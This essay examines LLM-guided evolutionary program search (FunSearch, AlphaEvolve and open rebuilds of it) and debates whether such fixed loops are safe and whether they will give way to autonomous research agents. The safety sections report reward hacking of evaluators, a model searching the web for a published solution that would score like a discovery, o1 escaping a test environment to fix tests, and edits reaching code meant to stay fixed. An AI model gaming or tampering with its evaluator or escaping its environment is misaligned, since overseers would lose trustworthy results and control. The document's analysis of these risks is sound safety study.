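# From Fixed Evolutionary Search Loops to Autonomous AI Research Agents

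## How a fixed evolutionary search loop works and which decisions it keeps from the model

Evolutionary program search improves programs by trial and selection. Software keeps a store of programs, makes altered copies of the good ones, runs the copies, and keeps those that score well. In genetic programming, an older form that dates back decades, the alterations were random edits from a list of permitted operations, and an expert had to draw up a suitable list for each kind of problem. In the early 2020s, researchers began using large language models (LLMs) to make the edits. An LLM is a neural network that continues a given text. It has learned common patterns of code from a vast number of human-written programs, so its edits make sense far more often than random ones.

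Google DeepMind's FunSearch (December 2023) and AlphaEvolve (May 2025) made the method widely known. Both found mathematical constructions better than any on record. In both systems, the language model wrote candidate programs, and nearly everything else followed rules that people had written before the run began.

### The loop

A person first supplies an evaluator, which is a program that runs a candidate and returns its score, and a starting program, which can be trivial. The harness, meaning the software around the model, then repeats five steps:

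1. Draw one or more past programs from the archive, the store of earlier candidates and their scores. High scorers have better odds.
2. Paste them into a prompt, usually with their scores and some instructions.
3. Send the prompt to the model, which replies with a new program or an edit to an old one. This is the candidate.
4. Run the evaluator on the candidate.
5. Put the candidate and its score in the archive, or throw it away if it failed or did too badly.

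In a fixed evolutionary search loop, people set the rules for selecting, storing and reusing candidates in advance, and the model only proposes candidates. In each round, it responds to the prompt and has no further part. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) notes that FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and several related systems generate each candidate, by default, in a single model request without tools for running code. The model therefore cannot run its program, read the error message and fix the fault before the program reaches the evaluator.

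### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, which evolves one function inside a program that otherwise stays as a person wrote it. Its main test was the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3. The problem is to find the largest possible cap set for a given n, and mathematicians know its exact size only up to n = 6.

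The fixed part, or skeleton, was a greedy algorithm that started from an empty set and kept adding the highest-priority vector that did not break the rule. The model wrote only the function `priority`, which takes a vector and returns a number. The starting version returned the same number for every vector. The evaluator ran the whole program and measured the resulting set.

Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, the weaker one named `priority_v0` and the stronger `priority_v1`, followed by only the first line of `priority_v2`. Codey, a Google model for code, wrote the body. It was not trained during the run. The team chose a fast model over a better one and drew on the order of a million samples from it. They believed it made little use of context about the problem, and described it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

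Most of the ingenuity sat in the archive. A search that always builds on its current best program tends to get stuck: every small change makes that program worse, and the better designs lie somewhere else entirely. FunSearch guarded against this with islands, separate populations that evolve without contact. Every four hours the harness wiped the half of the islands whose best programs scored lowest, and restarted each with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen survivor. Within an island it grouped programs that got identical scores on every test input, and picked group i with probability

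P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the group's score and T, the temperature, sets how strongly the choice leans towards high scores. With T = 1, a group that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to come up. With T = 0.5 it is about 7.4 times as likely. T fell steadily as an island filled with programs and then jumped back to its starting value, so that the search alternated between roaming and concentrating. Within the chosen group, shorter programs had better odds.

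FunSearch's main result was a cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8, larger than any known at the time. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch to raise the lower bound on the cap set capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap set grows with dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The larger part of the gain came after the researchers read the winning function, noticed that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically, and decided to restrict the search to symmetric solutions, which brought the bound to 2.2202.

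### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites keeps different kinds of solution apart, whereas islands keep populations apart. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains the algorithm with robots. The user picks a performance measure, such as speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight. The algorithm divides each feature into intervals to form a grid of cells, and each cell holds at most one robot, the fastest found so far in that range of height and weight. In every round, the algorithm picks a robot from the grid at random, alters it, measures the offspring, and finds its cell. It keeps the offspring if the cell is empty or if the offspring is faster than the robot already there, which it then replaces.

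A slow, tall robot therefore survives until the search finds a faster one of the same build, no matter how fast the short robots are. Keeping it is useful because altering a copy of a tall robot may produce a good short one. Searching all the cells at once allows a discovery in one cell to be used in another.

In program search, the features are properties of the code. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), which adapts AlphaEvolve to shortening prompts, uses six islands, each with its own grid of 48 cells sorted by code complexity and by how much the program compresses. At fixed intervals, the harness copies each island's best programs to its two neighbours. A person chose all of these numbers and features before the search started.

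### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) kept the loop but expanded almost every part of it. It edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch evolved a single Python function of ten to twenty lines. The user puts comment markers around the blocks that the model may change, and the rest of the code stays fixed as a skeleton. Prompts include several past programs with their scores and outputs, along with any equations, instructions or papers the user adds. The model responds with search-and-replace edits, each of which specifies an exact passage to remove and the text to replace it.

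Gemini 2.0 Flash proposed many candidates quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally proposed better ones. The search needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had needed millions, which made it practical to spend up to around 100 hours of computing on testing one candidate. To avoid wasting computing time on weak candidates, the user can set up a cascade of tests, in which a candidate reaches the longer tests only after doing well on the shorter ones. The archive draws on both islands and MAP-Elites.

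The result that drew most attention in 2025 was AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes seven instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 49 for the 4 × 4 case. Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's method as the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The model edited numerical search programs and did not write down the 48 products itself. The evaluator ran each program from many random starting points and recorded the lowest count it reached. It also rounded the entries of each solution to whole or half numbers, so that only exact solutions counted. The winning program took 15 successive edits.

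To test whether the loop did anything the model could not have done alone, the team switched parts of it off. In one variant, the harness gave the model the original program every time, so no changes accumulated. Others left out the added context or used only a small model. All of these variants did worse than the full system on the matrix task. The system's developers ran the comparison themselves, with three runs per setting, but the gaps were substantial.

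Google has turned DeepMind's AlphaEvolve into a cloud product (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). DeepMind calls the system a "coding agent", but the term more often refers to a language model that works over many steps with tools for reading files, writing code and running it. The model inside AlphaEvolve is not a coding agent in that sense, because it gets a prompt and returns an edit.

### One iteration by hand

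One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was to place 26 circles in a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sum had been 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.635. The problem is easy to state and its solutions are quick to check, and developers of later systems have used it repeatedly.

An arrangement gives each circle a centre (x, y) and a radius r. *Escher-Loop* (2026) requires every circle to lie inside the square and no two to overlap, so x and y must both lie between r and 1 − r, and the distance between any two centres must be at least the sum of the two radii. The score is the sum of all the radii, r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆.

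The programs in what follows are invented for illustration. Their scores are not, since they follow from the geometry.

In the selection step, the harness samples a parent program that divides the square into a 6 × 6 grid and puts a circle of radius 1/12 in 26 of the 36 boxes. The program's score is 26/12, or about 2.167.

To build the prompt, the harness adds the parent program's code and score to a fixed text. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reproduces the text used by OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. It tells the model that it is an expert in circle packing, gives AlphaEvolve's result of 2.635, and offers hints, such as that dense packings often follow hexagonal patterns and that perfect symmetry may not be best near the edges. It also asks for a program that places each circle explicitly and rules out programs that search for good positions.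 Whoever wrote the prompt therefore chose the target, some of the geometry and the type of program before the model wrote any code.

The model proposes an edit that replaces the grid with a 5 × 5 one with circles of radius 0.1. These 25 circles fill the square, and the one left over goes into the gap between four neighbours. The middle of the gap is 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.1414 from each of the four centres, so a circle of radius 0.1414 − 0.1 = 0.0414 fits.

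In the evaluation step, the evaluator runs the program, checks every circle against the walls and every other circle, and sums the radii to get 25 × 0.1 + 0.0414 = 2.5414. If the edit had given the last circle a radius of 0.05, its center would have needed to be at least 0.15 from the centers of its neighbors, but it was only 0.1414 away. The evaluator would have rejected the whole arrangement, and the model would not have had a second try in that round.

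The loop then stores the new program. Suppose the archive is a MAP-Elites grid sorted by program length, and the cell for this length already holds a program that scores 2.40 (an invented figure). The new program replaces it because it scores better. The parent stays in the archive if it sits in a different cell.

The search can also get stuck on the new program. With the centres where they are, no choice of radii scores above 2.5414, because enlarging the small circle shrinks each of its four neighbours by the same amount. Reaching 2.63 requires moving the circles off the grid and letting their sizes vary, and the first attempts at that may well score lower than the grid. An archive that kept only the top scorer would discard those attempts.

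### Who decides what

Nine decisions come up in any search of this kind.

| Decision | Who makes it in a fixed loop |
|---|---|
| The problem | A person, before the run |
| The evaluator | A person, before the run |
| Which past attempts to read | The harness, by a sampling rule that people wrote |
| The candidate | The model, within the code that people opened to change |
| When to test | The harness, which sends each candidate to the evaluator as soon as the model has replied |
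| What to remember | The harness, by the archive's rules |
| The search rule itself | The engineers who built the harness, and it stays the same throughout the run |
| Access to outside tools | A person, and the default is none |
| When to stop | A person, directly or through a budget |

Novikov and colleagues summarize AlphaEvolve in a diagram where the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". This is fair, but "AlphaEvolve" here includes both the model and the harness, and the harness determines most of the "how". By the count in the table, the model makes one of the nine decisions.

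The problem and the evaluator are fixed only during a run, and people revise both between runs. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the team could set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer the system towards valid solutions. The difference probably arises because a problem like fitting in as many circles as possible without overlap includes its own test, while a goal in applied science often doesn't.

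The markers that show which code the model may change do not always restrict its edits. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports that in version 0.5.1 of OpenEvolve, the routine that applies the model's edits did not enforce the boundaries of the marked blocks, so the model could edit code that people had meant to keep fixed.

Even AlphaEvolve, the best-known form of the loop, was not perfectly fixed, because a person could switch on two options that gave the model a part in further decisions. Under the first, called meta prompt evolution, the model writes some of the instructions and context for later prompts, and the harness evolves these in a separate archive. This gives the model some influence over what it will read. Under the second, a language model does part of the evaluation by grading qualities that are hard to put into a formula,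 such as a program's simplicity. The harness can add those grades to the score or discard candidates that fail, though Novikov and colleagues write that they had not optimised AlphaEvolve for evaluation by language models.

Tool access has its own row because it can change what a score means even when the evaluator stays the same. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that pairs program search with web search, and it includes the queries the model wrote for the 26-circle task. In one query, the model asked for explicit coordinates near the 2.6359 benchmark. In a later one, it asked for a solution file or downloadable code so that the next program could use the published arrangement directly. A program built from such a file would score close to the record, and the evaluator, which checks only walls and overlaps, would treat it the same as a discovery. Without web access, the model cannot look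 up published solutions during a run, although it may remember some from its training.

When to stop is the clearest example of a decision the loop keeps from the model. FunSearch users could retrieve the best program found so far at any time, and Mouret and Clune list the usual criteria for ending a run: a time limit, a computing budget, or some property of the archive, such as the share of cells filled.

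### Agency as a matter of degree

Simply asking whether such a system is an agent is of little help here. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and uses the word to emphasise that machine-learning systems are not fully under human control. It adds that recognising agency in a system does not reduce people's responsibility for harm. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) goes further and splits agency into separate graded scales, including the complexity of the goals an agent can handle and its generality, meaning the range of roles and tasks in which it works well.

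In program search, a model's agency can be measured by how many of the nine decisions it makes and how much depends on them. FunSearch ranks near the bottom because its model decides only the candidate. AlphaEvolve ranks slightly higher when its optional features are switched on. The two systems differ much more in generality. FunSearch needed a single short function with a fast test, while AlphaEvolve worked on open mathematical problems, data-centre scheduling and chip circuits. Between 2023 and 2025, these systems became far more capable and general, but the division of decisions between the model and the rest of the system hardly changed.

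The decisions differ in weight, so simply counting how many a model makes would be misleading. A model that chooses which past attempts to read can make a search faster or slower, but someone else's evaluator still determines what counts as success. If the model writes the evaluator, it sets that standard, even if it makes none of the other decisions on the list.

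## The arguments that such loops are safe and the arguments that they will not last

In a fixed loop the model makes one of the nine decisions, and that division is the basis of an argument that the loop is safe. The argument has four premises:

1. The model keeps no state between calls.
2. The model has no lasting goal.
3. The model acts only by proposing code.
4. The model cannot change the test that scores its code.

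If all four hold, the model cannot work towards anything beyond its next reply, and a bad program wastes only the time it takes to run.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe three "pillars" of agency that help in judging these premises: affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). Each comes in degrees. They claim that people risk losing control of a system only if it has all three, so taking away any one would remove most of that danger. A fixed loop keeps the model's intelligence and reduces the other two. The unchangeable test guards against a narrower danger, reward tampering, in which a system gains control of the mechanism that scores it.

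### How well the premises hold

The model starts afresh with every prompt. Bengio and colleagues want the same property in the system they propose, but they explain that feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query would turn it into an agent. A fixed loop does this in every round, keeping its memory in the archive, outside the model. A model could in principle leave a note for a later call in a code comment, but the note would arrive only if the program around it scored well enough for the harness to select it again.

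Whether the premise about goals holds depends on the model. Bengio and colleagues argue that a language model trained only to continue human text does not prefer one outcome over another. Further training to follow instructions and please human raters typically makes it goal-directed, and a prompt can supply a goal even without that training. The prompts in these loops always supply one, so the model has a goal chosen by a person for the length of one reply.

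It is harder to know whether it has any other goals, and the question matters more with newer models. FunSearch used Codey to complete a function. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenEvolve's fixed loop with Claude Opus 5, which the same experiments also used as a full coding agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book about the dangers of AI, argues that models tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this. If that is right, the premise can fail even if nobody changes the loop. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 getting out of its test environment to fix broken tests, but this required tools that a fixed loop does not provide.

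A model that only proposes code can still act through that code, because the harness runs it. What a candidate program can do depends on which files it can read, whether it can reach the network, and how long it may run. People also put the winning programs to use, and AlphaEvolve's included programs for scheduling work in data centres. Restricting the model to proposing code therefore limits what it can affect during the search only if someone has sealed off the machine, and it does not limit what the programs do when people use them afterwards.

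Keeping the model away from the test stops it from setting its own score, but it can still find programs that score well for the wrong reason. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, goal misspecification, and warn that strong optimisation can turn a small ambiguity in a stated goal into a serious failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier work allowed reward hacking, in which a candidate gets a high score by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the problem. Keeping the model away from the test also depends on correct software, and this can easily fail, as it did in the version of OpenEvolve whose editing routine ignored the marked blocks.

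### The loop as a whole

One objection is that even if the claims about the model are right, the system around it can still be agentic. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. In the same sense, a search harness prefers high scores to low ones. It also keeps a persistent state in its archive, acts by running code, and gets its intelligence from a language model. The system therefore has all three pillars of agency (goal-directedness, the ability to act, and intelligence) to some degree, even if no single component has them all.

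Selection can also do harm without any person or any part of the system trying to cheat. Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 happens to exploit a flaw in the evaluator and outscores every program that does not. A search that draws a million samples, as FunSearch did, will find about ten such candidates, and the sampling rule will then favour them as parents for new ones.

The loop lacks foresight. The harness ranks programs by score after they have run, and it cannot favour a program for its effects outside the test or hold back an exploit until people stop checking. The worst loss-of-control scenarios in the literature involve that kind of planning. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a system of AI services is not equivalent to an agent maximising a single measure of value, though he adds that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further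 study.

Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents might be safe to operate if their limited abilities make loss of control unlikely. This applies only partly to a fixed loop, because the model inside is general and the narrowness comes from the task and the test. The four premises therefore support only the conclusion that the loop gives the model little opportunity to pursue aims of its own. Whether the winning program does what people wanted depends on the evaluator.

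### The dispute over tool AI

People argued about whether useful AI would stay within such limits long before language models could write programs. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example, in the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It calculates which route scores best and displays it, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on it. Karnofsky thought nearly all software kept the calculation separable from the action. He expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, and thought the tool version would be far safer.

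Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Institute, disputed both the forecast and the claim of safety in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Engineers put a person in the loop only where the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, and Yudkowsky thought it usually doesn't. He also doubted that people could check a powerful tool's output. If it proposed a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, nobody could verify by inspection that the protein would fold as intended. And a program that plans well has to model the world and choose among possible actions whether it displays the plan or executes it, so most of the hard safety problems are the same in both cases.

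A short later post, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that a tool looking for the best plan will consider every resource its owner has, including the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let the tool act. The counterpart in program search would be a candidate program that calls the language model while it runs, which is possible only if someone gives candidates that access.

Fixed loops don't exactly match what either side describes. FunSearch executed every candidate it could, and its designers had replaced people in the inner cycle with an evaluator, so no person read a million programs. This weakens Yudkowsky's point about verification, since a program can check a cap set exactly in moments. It also means the loop's safety no longer depends on a person reading each proposal and deciding, which was central to Karnofsky's case.

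*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* treats Karnofsky's expectation as a forecast that can be checked against events. It has done badly as a forecast of what companies would build. By early 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents. Karnofsky's claim that tools could be extraordinarily useful has done better, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are good evidence for it.

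### Gwern's two arguments for agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, makes the most thorough case that tools will give way to agents. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure comes from the people who build, buy and compete with these systems.

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law. Under this law, if people account for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. If a person causes half the delay in a trading system, for example, improving the rest can at best double its speed. As the machine's share of the work improves, removing the person becomes the largest gain left. Gwern traces this pattern in "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players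 mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. Gwern allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but expects the pressure to remove people to persist.

The other argument, which Gwern considers more important, concerns intelligence. An agent can always choose to act as a tool by only answering questions. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It will often be better, because choosing what to compute and what to look at makes learning more efficient. For example, suppose the task is to find the point on a line where the answer switches from "no" to "yes". A learner given randomly placed examples needs on the order of 1/ε of them to get the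 error down to ε. A learner that picks its own examples can test the middle of the remaining interval each time and needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of about a thousand. Gwern lists such choices at every level of a neural network, from which part of an input to attend to, through which data to train on, to which experiment to run next.

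The argument is strong, but it uses "agent" very broadly, to include even the multi-armed bandit, a simple rule that shifts trials towards the options that have worked best so far. FunSearch's harness did something similar when it favoured high-scoring groups of programs. So the gain from adaptive choice does not show that the model should do the choosing. A sampling rule of a few lines may capture much of that gain while the model still writes one candidate at a time. One of Gwern's own examples, from queueing theory, supports this. Joining the shorter of two randomly picked queues cuts the worst expected delay sharply compared with joining one at random, but choosing among three or more adds little. If program search is similar, the first small transfer of control could bring most of the benefit, and there would be less pressure for later ones.

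### The Bitter Lesson applied to search rules

The claim that the model should do the choosing needs a further argument, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues take from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of the problem into a program, which helps at first and then stops helping. Eventually a more general method, which relies on search or learning and much more computation, outperforms that program. For example, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human knowledge of the game.

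Farahbakhsh and colleagues regard the rules of an evolutionary loop as another case of built-in human knowledge. Whoever sets those rules before the run is betting that they understand the problem better than the model will, which the paper finds ironic in systems meant to surpass human design. It argues that a stronger model can improve only the candidates if the rules are fixed, but can also improve the search if it runs the search itself. It adds that no single strategy is best for all problems, and that language models have already learned the classical strategies from their training text.

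In AgentDiscover, a coding agent therefore decides which past attempts to read, what to write, when to test it and what strategy to follow. The problem and the evaluator remain fixed. A server outside the agent's sandbox scores each submission, to keep the agent from tampering with its own score. Of the four safety premises, the developers gave up the lack of memory and the restriction to proposing code, but took care to keep the protected test. They report better scores at lower cost than earlier systems, mostly from single runs.

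Sutton's essay supports this design less than it first appears to. Its success stories are cases of simple search at large scale, and so is a fast model with a million samples and a plain selection rule. Islands and MAP-Elites contain no knowledge about cap sets or circles, so they are closer to the general "meta-methods" that Sutton wants researchers to build in. AgentDiscover includes a good deal of human design: a database with a particular structure, a steering message after every submission, and a scheme for restarting the agent with an empty context. If elaborate fixed rules perform poorly, researchers could let the model make those decisions, or they could simplify the rules. Farahbakhsh and colleagues had not analysed which strategies their agents used, so it is unclear whether the agents invented any or applied textbook rules at better moments.

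In any case, the lesson does not apply to the evaluator, because more computation can find a better way to reach a goal but does not supply the goal.

### The labour of writing a test

The evaluator is under a different pressure, which would exist even without competition, because writing a good test is tedious and difficult. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months on constraints and rewards for AlphaEvolve, which automates almost everything else.

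Amdahl's law applies here too. If a project's evaluator takes 30 days to write and the search takes one, an infinitely fast search would shorten the project by about 3 per cent. A model that halved the writing time by drafting the evaluator would shorten it by 48 per cent. As search improves, stating the problem takes up more of the remaining effort, and it becomes more tempting to hand that over as well. Gwern makes the related observation that nobody wants a low error rate on a benchmark for its own sake; they want to find a particular photograph. Similarly, a user of program search wants a faster data centre or a working drug, and writing the evaluator is a chore they have to do first.

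Letting a model write the test removes the fourth safety premise, because the model can then change the test. It is easy to do this without noticing, since asking a chatbot for a scoring script feels like ordinary programming help. People keep most of the control only if they read the script closely and correct it, rather than just checking that it runs. Gwern expects them to check less as they come to trust a system more.

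### Replies from the other side

Drexler argues that powerful AI need not come from general agents. In his model, AI development produces a growing collection of services that perform tasks, eventually including the task of developing new services. Agents are one kind of product among many. He grants that AI research may become automated and very fast, but holds that this does not require a single self-improving agent.

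Drexler separates tactical from strategic decisions and argues that competitive pressure gives people little incentive to hand the strategic ones to AI systems. He also distinguishes participating in a process from guiding and monitoring it, which he holds people can do from outside the central research loop. This directly answers the argument from Amdahl's law, because a person who is not on the critical path does not slow the process down. For program search, his argument suggests that people will readily let a model decide which past attempts to read but will keep choosing the problem and the test themselves. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later statement in which Drexler says he assumes that concerns about agents are important and does not mean to disregard them.

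This reply is weakest on the evaluator. Choosing the evaluator is a strategic decision because it defines success, but it looks to users like a technical task, so they may delegate it without deciding to delegate strategy.

Bengio and colleagues accept most of what Gwern predicts. They write that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic systems, so they call for regulation and international coordination. But they dispute that science needs agents. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. It keeps no memory between queries, and its training does not reward it for affecting the world.

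Such a system could still select good experiments, which Gwern presents as an agent's advantage. The method is to calculate how much each experiment would reduce uncertainty about which theory T is correct:

information gain = H(T) − E[H(T | result)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over the results that the theories predict. With two equally likely theories, H(T) is 1 bit. An experiment yields the full bit if the theories predict opposite results with certainty, and nothing if they predict the same result. People would then carry out or simulate the experiments the system suggests. Calculating which data to collect does not require a system that acts on its own behalf, so efficient learning is less closely tied to agency than Gwern argues.

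However, Scientist AI is a research plan, and it relies on neural networks to approximate these probabilities because calculating them exactly is generally intractable. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a user could turn the finished system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

The most practical reply comes from the economics of testing. Where a test is cheap and reliable, good judgment in the model is worth less, because the test will catch the mistakes. If each attempt costs m in model calls and e in testing, and has a probability p of producing an improvement, then

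cost per improvement = (m + e) / p

Suppose that a fixed loop pays $0.01 for a model call and $0.001 for a test, and that one candidate in 1,000 is an improvement. Each improvement then costs $11. An agent that reasons and experiments before submitting a candidate might succeed once in ten attempts, with $2 of model calls per attempt, so each improvement would cost about $20, more than with the fixed loop. If each test instead cost $50, as a long simulation might, an improvement would cost about $50,000 with the fixed loop and $520 with the agent. These figures are invented, and real attempts build on one another, so the success rate changes during a run. Even so, fixed loops that try many candidates should remain competitive where tests are cheap and lose ground to agents where tests are expensive. Fixed loops are therefore most secure in mathematics and well-specified programming, where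 they began, and least secure in laboratory science.

### What each side predicts

Both sides expect models to take over some decisions. They part over how far this goes and what drives it.

| Evidence | If the pressure towards agents prevails | If bounded loops hold their ground |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons at equal model spend | Agent-run search wins on most problems, and its lead grows with stronger models | Simple fixed loops stay close wherever tests are cheap and reliable |
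| Design of new systems | Models receive the search rule first, then the evaluator and the choice of problem | Models receive tactical decisions, and people keep the problem and the evaluator |
| Who writes evaluators | Models do, as soon as their drafts are passable | People write them or check them closely, because that is where they state what they want |
| Everyday use | Users prefer research agents even for problems that a fixed loop could solve | Fixed loops remain the usual choice for problems with checkable answers |

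A system like AgentDiscover, which lets the model control the search but not change the evaluator, is consistent with both sets of arguments. This division of labour could be stable or a temporary stage, and we can only learn which by seeing whether later systems keep the evaluator protected.

The safety argument also leads to predictions. If the model's lack of memory, tools and lasting goals provides much of the protection, then agents should exploit or tamper with evaluators more often than fixed loops do, given the same model and the same evaluator. If the protection comes mainly from the evaluator, agents and fixed loops should behave about equally well as long as the evaluator is sound and out of the model's reach, and problems should begin when the model can write the evaluator itself.

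## What the open replications of AlphaEvolve kept and changed

Google DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code, so outsiders who wanted the method had to rebuild it. They could have let the model make any of the nine decisions, so their choices are early evidence on whether people keep control of the evaluator. Four of the rebuilt systems have papers or documentation detailed enough to examine decision by decision: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, CodeEvolve and PACEvolve.

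### OpenEvolve

Asankhaya Sharma's OpenEvolve came out in May 2025, the same month as AlphaEvolve. The launch post, Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* (2025), describes four components that perform the same steps as AlphaEvolve's: a prompt sampler, an ensemble of language models, a pool of evaluators, and an archive with islands and MAP-Elites grids. A controller runs all four at once so that slow evaluations do not delay the rest.

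As with AlphaEvolve, the user supplies an evaluator and a marked-up starting program. OpenEvolve also takes a configuration file, which specifies the models, each model's share of the calls, the number of islands, the features used to sort programs into the grid, the number of past programs in each prompt, and the number of iterations.

OpenEvolve also gives the model more information than a score. The evaluator can return "artifacts", such as error messages and timing data, which the harness adds to the next prompt. The model still cannot rerun its own program, but it can see what went wrong in a later call. Artifacts seem to matter more than most settings. In tests by the company Dria, reported in *Towards Open Evolutionary Agents*, OpenEvolve made programs 1.29 times as fast with artifacts and 1.07 times as fast without them. Doubling the migration rate between islands changed the figure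 only from 1.29 to 1.25.

The September 2026 documentation of OpenEvolve describes a good deal of human guidance, although it also promises new algorithms with "No human guidance needed." It calls the system message, the standing instructions at the top of every prompt, arguably the most important component, and recommends writing it in stages. The user runs 20 to 50 iterations, notes where the search gets stuck or makes poor choices, adds advice on those points, and runs another batch. A sample message for graphics-processor code names the hardware, sets a target of 5 to 15 per cent, and lists memory techniques to try. It also tells the model not to change the algorithm's correctness, but the model may not comply, so the evaluator has to enforce this.

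OpenEvolve's circle-packing result shows how much this guidance can matter. The first program placed the 26 circles in rings and scored about 1.87. By generation 10 the search had found a hexagonal pattern that scored 2.18, and by generation 100 a staggered grid that scored 2.32. The final program used a standard numerical optimiser and reached 2.634. The run had two phases, and between them a person enlarged the population from 60 to 70, added a fifth island, lowered the share of effort spent refining good programs, and rewrote the system prompt to suggest optimisation techniques. The launch post credits OpenEvolve with discovering "the power of mathematical optimization", but it also calls the two-phase strategy crucial.

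The post also correctly describes 2.634 as within 0.04 per cent of AlphaEvolve's 2.635, but 2.634 was the record before AlphaEvolve, so that gap is AlphaEvolve's entire improvement. The slogan is true of a single run, which proceeds without human attention once it starts, but not of the series of runs that produced the result.

### How ShinkaEvolve picks parents, rejects copies and chooses models

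*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, aims to find good programs with fewer evaluations. It keeps AlphaEvolve's islands, archive and marked blocks, but changes how the harness picks parents, which candidates it tests, and which model it calls.

The parent rule gives each program i on an island a weight

w_i = σ(λ(F_i − F_med)) × 1 / (1 + N_i), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

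and picks it with probability w_i / Σ_j w_j. F_i is the program's score, F_med the median score on the island, and N_i the number of offspring the program already has. λ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores, and the team set it to 10.

Suppose an island holds three programs that score 2.20, 2.40 and 2.60, and none has offspring yet. The first part of the formula gives them 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88, so their chances of being selected are about 8, 33 and 59 per cent. Once the best program has nine offspring, its weight drops to a tenth of what it was, and the chances become 17, 71 and 12 per cent. The search therefore shifts to the middle program automatically. The σ function also caps the reward for a high score, unlike FunSearch's exponential rule, so one outstanding program cannot crowd out the rest.

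Lange and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. Always starting from the original program did worst, while always starting from the current best program did well early and then stalled.

The second change filters out near-copies. A language model often returns a program that differs from an earlier one only in its variable names or a constant, and testing it wastes an evaluation. ShinkaEvolve therefore passes the changeable part of each candidate through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The harness compares the new list with those of the other programs on the island by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95, a second language model judges whether the candidate is meaningfully different. In the team's tests, the embedding filter substantially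 improved results on circle packing, and adding the judge helped only marginally. Rejecting a candidate saves its evaluation but not the model call that generated it, so the filter reduces the number of evaluations more than the total cost.

The third change concerns which model to call. ShinkaEvolve treats each available model as one arm of a multi-armed bandit and adapts a standard rule named UCB1, which in its usual form favours the model with the highest value of

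average reward + c √(2 ln n / n_k)

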